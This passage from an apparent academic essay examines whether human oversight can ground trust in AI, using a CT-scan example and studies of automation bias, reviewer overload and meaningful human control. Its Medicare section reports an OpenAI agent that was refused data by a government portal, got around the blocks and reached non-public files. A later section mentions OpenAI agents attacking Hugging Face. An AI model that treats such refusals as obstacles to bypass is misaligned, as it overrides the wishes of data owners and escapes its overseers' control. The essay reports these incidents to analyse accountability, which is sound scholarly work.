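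Trufanova (2025), in *Trustworthiness and Responsibility as the Key Issues of the AI Application*, argues that only a subject that acts on its own reasoning and free will can be responsible, and that AI is not such a subject. A knife does not need to be responsible, as long as it is sharp and people use it well. On matters of health, freedom or dignity, she wants a human expert to make the decision and answer for it, while the AI system has only an "advisory vote". She distinguishes this from a person routinely approving the system's decisions.

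In Trufanova's main example, an AI assistant calculates that amputating a patient's whole leg gives a 90% chance of saving him from sepsis, and that amputating only the toes is riskier. A surgeon may still amputate only the toes, because he understands what losing a leg would mean to the patient. He may be wrong and have to operate again, but the decision is his. Trufanova thinks that only a human can understand the value at stake. A simpler reading is that someone asked the assistant about the patient's survival but not about his ability to walk. Either way, the surgeon must answer for the choice, even if he follows the calculation.

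Trufanova's condition is stricter than premise 3, which allows a system to act first if people can detect and correct its failures. Automatic emergency brakes in cars, for example, have to act before a driver can decide. A manufacturer can still test the brakes, investigate crashes and recall faulty cars. If it does these things well, passengers may trust it under the argument from oversight. Trufanova's condition seems to forbid the brakes, unless the decision to install them counts as the human decision.

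AI assistants may also harm users while doing exactly what their developers want. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, when it actually favours airlines and hotels that have paid the developer. An overseer who looked only for malfunctions would miss this. Manzini and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, therefore argue that users need grounds to believe that both the assistant and its developer are competent and aligned with the user's interests. For premise 3, "failures" must then include cases in which the system works as designed but the design puts someone else's interests first.

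Manzini and colleagues ask for evidence at three levels:

| Level | Examples of evidence | Why it is not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the assistant | Safety research; tests of how the assistant affects its users | Developers cannot foresee every use, such as two assistants competing for the same concert tickets |
| The developer's practices | Published commitments; internal review; testing teams independent of the builders | Developers have commercial interests and some legitimate secrets, and the field has few settled standards |
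| Governance by third parties | Regulation; outside audits; ways for users to seek redress | Several companies may share the work, which makes it hard to say who is accountable |

Manzini and colleagues give a fuller account of premise 4 than the argument from oversight does. But they treat the evidence partly as a substitute for trust in developers, whereas in the argument from oversight it is a reason to trust them.

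In *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues argue that trust is fundamentally a relation between people and extends to machines only by analogy. In their view, someone who trusts an algorithm's output is really trusting the process behind it and the people who designed that process. Those designers depend in turn on producers and regulators, so trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and artefacts. They add that an organisation can be trusted more directly than a machine because it consists of people.

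McIntyre, Conover and Russo (2025), in *A Network Approach to Public Trust in Generative AI*, argue that politicians, the media, universities and government bodies, as well as the AI industry, influence whether the public trusts generative AI. They conclude that policymakers who want trustworthy AI must first restore trust in democratic institutions. They may be right about what causes public trust, but trust in a particular use of AI doesn't require this. A patient can have good reason to trust one hospital's use of a CT tool even in a country with very bad newspapers. Their point has more force for premise 4, because a patient rarely inspects anything herself. She learns about the hospital from regulators, journalists and other doctors, and if they are unreliable, her evidence is too.

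The network accounts correctly place trust outside the machine, but they don't specify whom a patient should ask when something goes wrong. Nobody can demand an explanation from a network. The argument from oversight works only if particular people or organisations in the network each have a commitment that others can state.

### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons offers the most developed answer to how much control people must have over a system before their commitments cover what it does. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the term "meaningful human control" to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by Article 36, a non-governmental organisation. By 2014, meaningful human control had become a central theme of United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude cases such as a soldier who presses a button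 whenever a light comes on, without knowing what the weapon has found.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea a philosophical basis in 2018. Liu and Xu explain that the 2018 account builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. The theory requires that an action come from a mechanism that recognises and responds to reasons, and that the mechanism be the person's own. A driver who would brake for a child is in control of her driving in this sense even if no child appears, but a driver having a seizure is not.

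Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted these conditions to systems made up of people and machines. The first condition, tracking, requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people in the circumstances. Suppose the CT tool also sets the order in which the radiologist reads scans. It tracks the reason the doctors care about if it moves a patient up the list because she probably has a bleed, but not if it moves her up because the newer scanner, which produces clearer images, took her scan.

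The other condition, tracing, requires a path from the system's behaviour and effects back to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of the system. That person may be a designer, a user or a regulator. Tracing fails if the only person who approved the CT tool was a purchasing manager who didn't know that the developer had tested it only on adults.

Neither condition requires anyone to watch each step, so a fast system can be under meaningful human control even when nobody is supervising it. Constant supervision isn't enough for such control if the supervisors don't understand the system or if it doesn't respond to the reasons that matter to them.

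Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, apply this theory to trust. They argue that what people call trust in AI is really "functional dependence", which rests on expectations about performance. This dependence may give users a false sense of security, because a long run of good results makes them less watchful and a friendly, humanlike design makes them less critical. It may also lead to a responsibility gap, Matthias's problem of harms for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Wang and Liu think tracking addresses the false security and tracing addresses the gap.

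For tracking, Wang and Liu borrow an idea from engineers of self-driving cars, who specify the conditions in which a car can operate. Wang and Liu want designers to also specify where a system should and should not operate. For example, the CT tool can score a small child's scan, but it should not if nobody has tested it on children. Stating such limits in advance helps users keep their expectations of the system realistic.

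For tracing, they describe two links between people and the system. A "forward link" records the human choices that shape the system's behaviour, such as the training data, the objective and the threshold for raising an alarm. A "backward link" uses version numbers and logs of how people used the system to connect an outcome to the decisions that contributed to it. After a missed bleed, the hospital should be able to find out which version of the tool scored the scan, what threshold it used and who chose that threshold. This doesn't require fully explaining what happened inside the neural network.

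Wang and Liu conclude that trust between humans and machines can become a normative relation, grounded in human control and clear responsibility. The argument from oversight supports a more modest conclusion. Good records of who set the alarm threshold may entitle a patient to an explanation from that person, but they don't give the tool any commitments of its own.

Meaningful human control also leaves open whose reasons the system must track. A hospital manager wants the list of scans to move quickly, while a patient wants somebody to find her bleed. A weapon that responded perfectly to the reasons of a commander who wanted to kill civilians would count as under meaningful human control, unless the theory excluded his reasons on moral grounds. Liu and Xu report that there is no universally accepted definition of meaningful human control, and that the United States has criticised the idea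 as subjective and ambiguous. If oversight is to ground trust, the system must at least track the reasons of the people expected to trust it, since a patient has little cause to trust a system that tracks only the hospital's budget.

### The audited tax adviser

Oversight might make trust unnecessary. Pritchard gives the example of a client who knows her tax adviser is slapdash. She doesn't trust him, but she can still rely on him to do a good job because his boss regularly audits his work. By the same reasoning, if overseers reliably catch the CT tool's mistakes, a patient can rely on the whole arrangement without trusting anybody.

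Manzini and colleagues welcome replacing trust with "confidence" in many cases. By confidence they mean reliance based on outside norms and mechanisms, such as professional certificates and laws, rather than on beliefs about someone's motives. A patient can have this kind of confidence in a doctor she has never met. The more evidence people have, the less they need to trust, so good documentation can largely replace direct trust in a developer. They add that it cannot do so completely, because the behaviour of complex AI systems remains uncertain.

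The tax example is less damaging to the argument from oversight than it looks. The client doesn't trust the adviser, but she seems to trust his boss. If the boss had stopped auditing months ago without telling her, she could rightly feel betrayed. In the CT case, the tool takes the adviser's place and the radiologist takes the boss's. Trust is again placed in the person who checks the work, as the argument recommends. But the adviser has a commitment of his own, so the client could resent him as well, while the patient could resent only the people around the tool.

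But the client needs a reason to trust the boss. Perhaps the client trusts her only because the tax authority inspects the firm, and trusts the tax authority only because a national audit office inspects it. If every checker needs another checker, the chain either never ends or ends with someone nobody checks.

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, Onora O'Neill argued that measures to make people keep their word must rest on trust at some point, because life offers no complete guarantees. She also warned that accountability can damage what it is meant to protect, because professionals faced with targets and constant demands for records may start to work for the targets. A radiologist judged by how often she agrees with an AI tool would have a reason to agree with it. O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", which leaves professionals room for judgement and has independent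 people report on their work.

The chain of checkers also doesn't need a final, perfect auditor, because radiologists, regulators, courts, journalists and patients' groups can catch one another's failures. We still have to trust each checker, but only with a narrower task. Trusting an auditor to count missed bleeds honestly takes less evidence than trusting a hospital with everything it does to its patients. This works only if the checkers are reasonably independent, since an auditor whose income depends on the hospital may fail along with it.

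But the objection is right about one kind of oversight. Suppose the radiologists check the tool's scores only because they fear an inspection. A patient who knows this relies on their fear, as Baier's shoppers relied on the security guard. She has little reason to expect proper checks when an inspection is unlikely. Since no auditor sees every scan, the patient is protected mostly by radiologists who look carefully even when nobody would notice if they didn't. Audits can make such care more likely, but the patient still has to trust the radiologists to take it.

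### Blame without power

An overseer may also be blamed for failures she had little or no power to prevent. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. When an automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator may similarly absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker.

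A radiologist might have forty seconds for each scan and have to write a justification whenever she rejects the AI tool's score. Suppose she accepts a low score and the patient turns out to have a bleed. The hospital points out that the final decision was hers. Premise 2 formally holds, because the hospital can discipline a named person with professional duties. But premise 3 is false, because she had no realistic way to detect the failure. The arrangement wrongs her and misleads any patient who was reassured by a human's involvement.

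Wang and Liu describe the same injustice from both sides. Responsibility may fall on an operator or designer who could not intervene, while the people who could really influence the system escape because nobody gave them clear duties. As a remedy they adopt a rule from Frank Flemisch and colleagues, which can be written as:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A person should be responsible only for what she has the authority to control, and she should have that authority only over what she can control. If a radiologist can read only 50 scans carefully in a shift, the hospital shouldn't make her responsible for 200.

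The rule protects overseers, but it doesn't protect patients by itself. It only stops a person's responsibility from exceeding their authority, so it is satisfied even if nobody is responsible for anything. The tracing condition helps because it requires at least one suitable person to answer for whatever the system does, including the other 150 scans. The obvious candidates are the managers who set the workload, because they could have hired more radiologists or sent the tool fewer scans. Together, the two requirements move responsibility up to the people who decided how much oversight there would be.

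Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations share control. Manzini and colleagues describe this "many hands" problem for AI assistants. The developer of the underlying model controls it but cannot anticipate every application, while the deployer that turns it into an assistant knows the application but may have no access to the model. Neither can meet premise 3 alone. They might meet it together if, for example, a contract obliged the deployer to report failures and the developer to repair them. A hospital that found the CT tool's weakness on the older scanner would need such an arrangement, because it could stop using the tool on those scans but could not retrain it.

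Elish's objection therefore doesn't refute the argument from oversight, but it rules out the easiest way of satisfying it, which is to name a person as responsible for a process she cannot influence. Experiments are needed to determine whether real overseers detect enough errors, even when they have time and authority.

### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows that Premise 2 is less simple in practice, although it looks like the safest of the four because companies sign contracts and courts can fine them. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines online. A statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused it some of the information it was looking for. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent then found a way around the blocks and reached non-public files.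 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

The harm was small. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that the information involved was aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI found the incident in a review of its models' behaviour, which it began after its agents attacked the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had noted the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI didn't email the Australian government until 10 September, 84 days after the event, and the government didn't notice the email that day. On 6 October OpenAI called its own response "not good enough".

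Much of this supports premise 2. OpenAI both developed and used the agent, so no second company could be blamed, and nobody asked the agent to apologise. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had taken actions it did not intend. By calling its response inadequate, it accepted that there was a standard it should have met. The government set up a taskforce to review how it handles such incidents and began a forensic investigation with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency.

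The agent did not meet the tracking condition of meaningful human control on 18 June, because it treated the portal's refusals as obstacles when they reflected the wishes of the people responsible for the data. The tracing condition was met at the level of the company, but only weeks later. This delay also counts against premise 3, because a review in August could not prevent what the agent did in June. If the files had contained patient records, the patients would have gone at least twelve weeks without knowing they might need to protect themselves.

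The delay also reveals a weakness in premise 2. For four of those weeks OpenAI knew about the breach and the government did not, so the government could not demand an explanation. Even a company that can be held to account may avoid it for as long as it alone knows what happened. A company also loses fairly little by admitting a breach. Holding it to account requires somebody who can impose consequences, and Australians who had never used an OpenAI product could not threaten to stop being its customers.

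Premise 2 is therefore true of OpenAI in a qualified form, because others can hold the company to account only once they find out what its systems have done. Premise 2 thus depends on premise 4 more than the numbered list suggests. A legal duty to report such incidents within a few days would make oversight less dependent on a company's willingness to come forward, provided the government also assigned staff to read the reports.

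## How well people oversee AI systems

The argument from oversight depends on people being able to detect and correct an AI system's failures. To judge how well they do this, we need to know how many correct results they reject as well as how many failures they catch, because people with the power to reject results may reject correct ones too.

### When checking adds errors

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the overseer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly overrides. With her help the error rate is e(1 − h) + f(1 − e). Oversight therefore lowers the number of errors only if

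h·e > f·(1 − e)

Suppose the radiologist catches 60% of the CT tool's errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct results. For 1,000 scans, on average:

| Tool's error rate | Errors without her | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors with her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 20 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

The radiologist is equally skilled in both rows, but she does harm in the second because the better tool gives her fewer errors to catch and more correct results to spoil. With these values of *h* and *f*, she breaks even when the tool is wrong about 4.8% of the time. In general, an overseer helps only if *h* is more than (1 − e)/e times as large as *f*. That threshold rises steeply as the tool improves, from 19 times at a 5% error rate to 99 times at a 1% error rate.

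This calculation treats all errors alike, but a missed bleed can kill a patient, while a false alarm may cost only a second look. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accordingly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the tool with the 1% error rate misses five bleeds and raises five false alarms:

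| | Missed bleeds | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Radiologist may override any result | 4.85 | 28.85 | 33.7 |
| Radiologist may override only "no bleed" | 2 | 31.85 | 33.85 |

If she may override any result, she finds three of the missed bleeds but dismisses almost three that the tool had found. Her work is then worthwhile only if a missed bleed is at least about 159 times as bad as a false alarm. If she may only add alarms, it has to be about nine times as bad, which is easy to believe for bleeding in the brain. This second arrangement leads to slightly more errors in total, but most patients would probably prefer it.

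### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Few hospitals know their own values of *h* and *f*. Experiments give some idea of them, starting with those on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system despite contrary evidence. Automation bias lowers *h* in two ways. An overseer may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or she may follow an alarm despite having the evidence to reject it. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies of it with a focus on healthcare. Most of the studies found that clinicians performed better overall with computer support, but people often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced.

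In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) deliberately gave doctors some wrong advice. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each doctor saw eight chest X-rays online, each with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis, and gave a final diagnosis for each. The suggestion was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI system and the rest as from an experienced radiologist.

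| When the advice was wrong | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a wrong diagnosis both times | 27.54% | 41.73% |
| Gave the right diagnosis both times | 28.26% | 17.32% |

Labelling the advice as coming from AI did not significantly change the doctors' accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they believed it came from AI, but they followed it just as readily.

Two cases are too few to sort doctors into types, though Gaube and colleagues call those who failed both times "susceptible". Judging by the percentages, radiologists gave the right diagnosis in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had had an even chance in each case, a quarter would have failed twice and a quarter would have succeeded twice, which is close to what happened. No personal characteristic that the researchers measured significantly predicted who would be susceptible.

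The study also gives rough values for *h* and *f*. For the radiologists, *h* was about 50%. They did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice. If this means percentage points, they were right about 90% of the time when the advice was right, so *f* was nearly 10%. An overseer with these values reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 16% of the time. A quarter of the advice in the experiment was wrong, so the radiologists improved on it. But if they had responded the same way to a tool with a 5% error rate, they would have more than doubled its errors.

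Doctors might do better in a real hospital. The experiment put no patient at risk, and doctors who knew that a tool was right 95% of the time might override it less often. But they might also follow its errors more readily, and the study cannot show which effect would be larger.

### What hundreds of experiments show on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the arrangements they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output, roughly as an overseer would. They compared the results using Hedges' *g*, which expresses differences in standard deviations so that results from experiments with different measures can be averaged.

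On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did better than both when people were better than the AI system (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI system alone when the AI system was better (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows the division well, because it used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI system for different tasks:

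| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI system was wrong in 27% of cases on both tasks. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, participants must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, they added more errors than they removed. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the system. If they are right, this would explain why oversight works worst where deployers have the strongest reason to use AI.

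Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI system alone, people with AI again did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

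One reason for caution about the newer figures is that AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Both analyses are also slightly harsh on the combination, since they compare it with whichever side did better in the same experiment, which may have been partly luck. But the second analysis found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies, which makes it hard to dismiss.

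### Why people spoil good results

Rieger, Onnasch and colleagues (2025) examine why highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing performance. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind that draws on their paper, reports the same pattern in baggage screening, face matching and medical diagnosis. The main worry used to be that people would follow the system when it was wrong, but with a very accurate system, they more often disagree with it when it is right. In the terms used above, the main danger has shifted from a low *h* to a high *f*.

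The article gives three reasons. A person who is legally and ethically responsible for a decision wants to contribute to it, and approving result after result feels wrong. People also underestimate how accurate the systems are, even after seeing the statistics. And they are more willing to dismiss advice that they think comes from a machine. The 2021 study of X-rays only partly supports the last reason, because the radiologists rated AI advice lower but followed it no less.

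The first reason suggests a problem with some of the rules meant to protect people. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some call for "meaningful" oversight. Several guidance documents in the last group warn that if officials agree with the algorithm too often, their decisions should count as automated.

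It is sensible to worry that overseers approve AI results without checking them, but a low override rate alone cannot show whether they do. A perfect overseer of a CT tool with a 1% error rate would agree with it 99 times in 100. If her hospital expected her to reject 5% of the tool's results, at least 40 of every 50 rejections would be mistakes. Planting errors among the results could help to distinguish an excellent overseer from one who never looks.

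The usual remedies for over-reliance on AI have a mixed record. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. He also cites studies in which explanations made people more inclined to follow an algorithm even when it was wrong. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a more recent study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by its users. The researchers concluded that a good system and a brief training session are not enough for a hospital or a cockpit, and that organisations should test people and algorithms together, including when the algorithm performs poorly.

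The evidence on whether explanations help people may be changing. The 2024 meta-analysis found that they made no significant difference, but in the 2026 analysis people gained more when the AI system gave explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer result as exploratory, because the experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways too. The result also compares people using AI with people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people outperform the AI system.

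### Where oversight helped

The bird images are one success, and child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is another. An algorithm there scores reports of possible neglect or abuse. Green mentions an evaluation in which staff overrode many of its erroneous scores, which he treats as an exception to the general pattern. A likely reason is that the staff knew things about a family that the score left out. A radiologist who looks at the same image as the CT tool has no such advantage unless she also knows something the image doesn't show, such as that the patient fell that morning.

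The type of task also matters. In the 2024 meta-analysis, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and somewhat better when it was to produce something open-ended, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two types of task was. Most oversight consists of accepting or rejecting something, which is a choice between fixed options.

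Dividing the work between people and AI may also help. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show much. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than those of people alone, and than those of whichever did better alone, people or AI. Other features of those experiments may explain the association. But a benefit would make sense, because a person who handles the cases the system does badly has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to change by mistake.

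In these successes, people either knew something the system did not or did the part of the work that suited them, and none depended on a person simply being present.

### Unfair outputs and fading skills

Evidence collected by Green shows that human overseers can add to discrimination, which lawmakers often want them to prevent along with ordinary mistakes. In several parts of the United States, judges see an algorithm's estimate of how risky it would be to release a defendant before trial, and they often override recommendations to release people. Studies also found that judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score, so introducing the scores widened racial disparities in detention.

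Police officers in London made the opposite mistake when they oversaw a live facial recognition system. They were not required to follow it, but they judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. An officer can at least check a face match by looking at the person in front of him. Discrimination is often harder to see in a single case. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 40% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men. A recruiter who reviews the rejected women one at a time may find a plausible reason for each rejection, because any one of them might also have been rejected if she were a man. The difference appears only when someone compares the results for both groups. Gaube and colleagues' 2026 framework likewise describes monitoring for fairness between groups as work on many decisions at once.

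An overseer's skill can also decline over time. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the remaining part harder and weaken the worker's skills. If a radiologist reads fewer scans unaided, she may become worse at noticing when the tool is wrong. Her *h* would then fall over the years, and an afternoon's experiment would overstate the protection she gives later. Vaccaro and colleagues say their estimates do not establish how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skill. We can therefore infer little from the large averages above about an overseer in her fifth year, and a hospital should measure how well its own staff read scans without the tool.

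### Checking the work of an agent

An AI agent's work gives an overseer more to check than a score does. *Looks Fine to Me* (October 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes produced code with a silent defect. The researchers recorded participants' actions, gaze, physiological signals and self-reports. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not reveal the defect, while others misread evidence of it.

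The last failure is troubling because more time or information might not fix it. In an earlier study by the same team, 12 users accepted plausible work without examining it thoroughly and realised this only afterwards.

A better display may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that operates a computer. With a display that listed the agent's steps and summarized them, participants missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The time saved is useful, but a company that asked its staff whether the interface helped would probably hear that it did, and might wrongly conclude that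 they were catching more errors.

Some people oversee an AI system by redoing its work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which participants had to oversee a system that graded students' tests. Most started to grade every test by hand and compare their grades with the system's. This gives an overseer an independent opinion, which should protect against automation bias, but it takes at least as long as grading without AI. The groups then proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the system to do worse, such as those with no points, full points or unusual answers.

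Even redoing an agent's work may not be enough to catch its errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch these errors by reviewing outputs alone, and that someone must judge an agent's actions while it is still running. For example, if an agent deletes a patient's old records while writing a good summary, someone who checks only the summary will miss the deletion.

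These studies are small, and people may take more care with code they will have to maintain themselves. More broadly, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues that the field's experiments mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures, and that the rest of the literature is largely conceptual. Workplace records are therefore valuable, even though they seldom show how many errors people missed.

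### More work than anyone can read

The best such record comes from a software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before the team merges it into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

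Total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing grew only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The company relied increasingly on automated reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

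The total number of pull requests tripled, so the counts changed differently from these shares. The number that no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two-thirds, so people were doing more real reviewing than before, though it covered a smaller share of the work. About half of all pull requests still received approval without any comment, so the number of silent approvals roughly tripled too.

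Despite all this, the rate at which developers reverted (undid) merged changes stayed flat or fell slightly. The share of pull requests that the team merged also changed little, from 91% to 85%, although the unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%. It is unclear from these figures whether the loss of human review did harm.

The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since a surge in broken code would have forced developers to undo more changes. He and colleagues also found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, though they consider this check coarse. The merge rate is weaker evidence, because fewer reviewers were deciding what to merge and review had become partly automated.

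But a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault, so the revert rate would stay the same if twice as many changes were faulty and people noticed half as large a share of the faults. The rate also misses security holes that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out these problems. Even if quality did hold up, the reason could be that the AI-written code was good, that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch, or that the human reviewers never caught much.

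At this company, AI-written pull requests were about as likely to receive a human review as others by the same author in the same month, and they attracted about 9% more human comments. The problem therefore seems to be the volume of work, rather than reviewers neglecting what AI writes. Public code on GitHub, a site where developers share software, gives some support to this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses AI projects from 224 organisations there. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors account for much of it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people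 who run many agents. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain the whole difference between them and other contributors.

The effect of too much work depends on how the overseer copes with it. Suppose the radiologist can read only a quarter of the scans carefully and lets the rest through unread. Over all the scans, her *h* falls from 60% to 15% and her *f* from 3% to 0.75%, so her overall effect, good or bad, is a quarter of what it was. If she instead hurries through every scan, she may catch fewer errors but override just as many correct results. Her oversight can then do more harm than good, even if it helped before.

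People can also discover what AI agents are doing too late to stop them. As with the Medicare portal, OpenAI identified its agents' attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July. The victim reported the attack before the developer found the cause, which is worrying for anyone who relies on a developer's oversight.

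### The reassurance of a human in the loop

People nevertheless find human oversight reassuring. Aoki found in 2021 that people initially trust an AI system more when they learn that a human is in the loop. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* reports that a growing number of later studies have similarly found that both the public and the people affected by a decision feel more comfortable with AI when a human takes part. The article contrasts this strong evidence with the limited evidence that oversight reduces risk.

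The article describes two imaginary hospitals that use the same AI system, "DocBot", to plan treatment. One follows DocBot automatically, while doctors at the other review its plans. If DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors are right in 80%, as the article supposes at one point, the doctors improve on DocBot only if their rate of catching its errors is more than nine times their rate of spoiling its correct plans. The radiologists in the 2021 experiment had a ratio of about five, so patients might well be safer at the first hospital, although most people would presumably choose the second.

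Patients can have other reasons to prefer that a doctor be involved. They may expect a doctor to consider their circumstances, explain the plan, listen to an objection or answer for a mistake. These are real benefits, but a doctor who doesn't understand why DocBot chose a treatment cannot explain the choice, and one without authority to change the plan cannot act on an objection. According to In-Mind, even a purely symbolic human role can make AI seem more familiar.

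This kind of trust does not always lead to a bad result. A nervous patient who accepts DocBot's plan only because a doctor signed it may still be better off if DocBot is better than an unaided doctor. The danger is that her trust depends on the signature, so it would be just as strong if DocBot were worse. In McLeod's terms, her trust may be justified, since she has little reason to doubt that the doctor checked the plan, but it isn't well-grounded.

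Institutions can make the same mistake with more serious consequences. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias, but it allowed judges to use the program in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion and received a written list of those concerns. Green objects that judges often use this discretion in punitive and racially biased ways, so the safeguard that made the program acceptable was unreliable. He argues that such oversight policies can encourage governments to adopt flawed algorithms they might otherwise have rejected. Like Elish, he warns that the blame can fall on frontline staff.

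A hospital could go wrong in the same way without lying. It announces that a radiologist reviews every result from its CT tool, so more patients and referring doctors accept the tool. The number of scans doubles, but the hospital hires nobody. The announcement is still true and patients trust it as much as before, but the radiologist has half as long to look at each scan.

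## What effective oversight requires of design

The radiologist whose workload has doubled may still reject any score from the CT tool, but she has less time to find out which scores to reject. Formal authority is only part of what an overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be mainly the reduction of risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

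| Condition | What the overseer needs | How it can fail on the CT ward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change what the system does or what follows from it | The patient goes home on the tool's result before she opens the scan |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of what would reduce it | Nobody has told her that the scan came from the older scanner |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | It is four in the morning and her attention keeps drifting |
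| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce risk, with due regard for other interests | Her bonus depends on how many reports she signs |

Sterz and colleagues also hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. On their account, an overseer is effective if she has this responsibility and fitting intentions. This helps explain what is wrong with a moral crumple zone, where an overseer who has no time to study a case is blamed for the outcome even though she lacks much of the responsibility for it.

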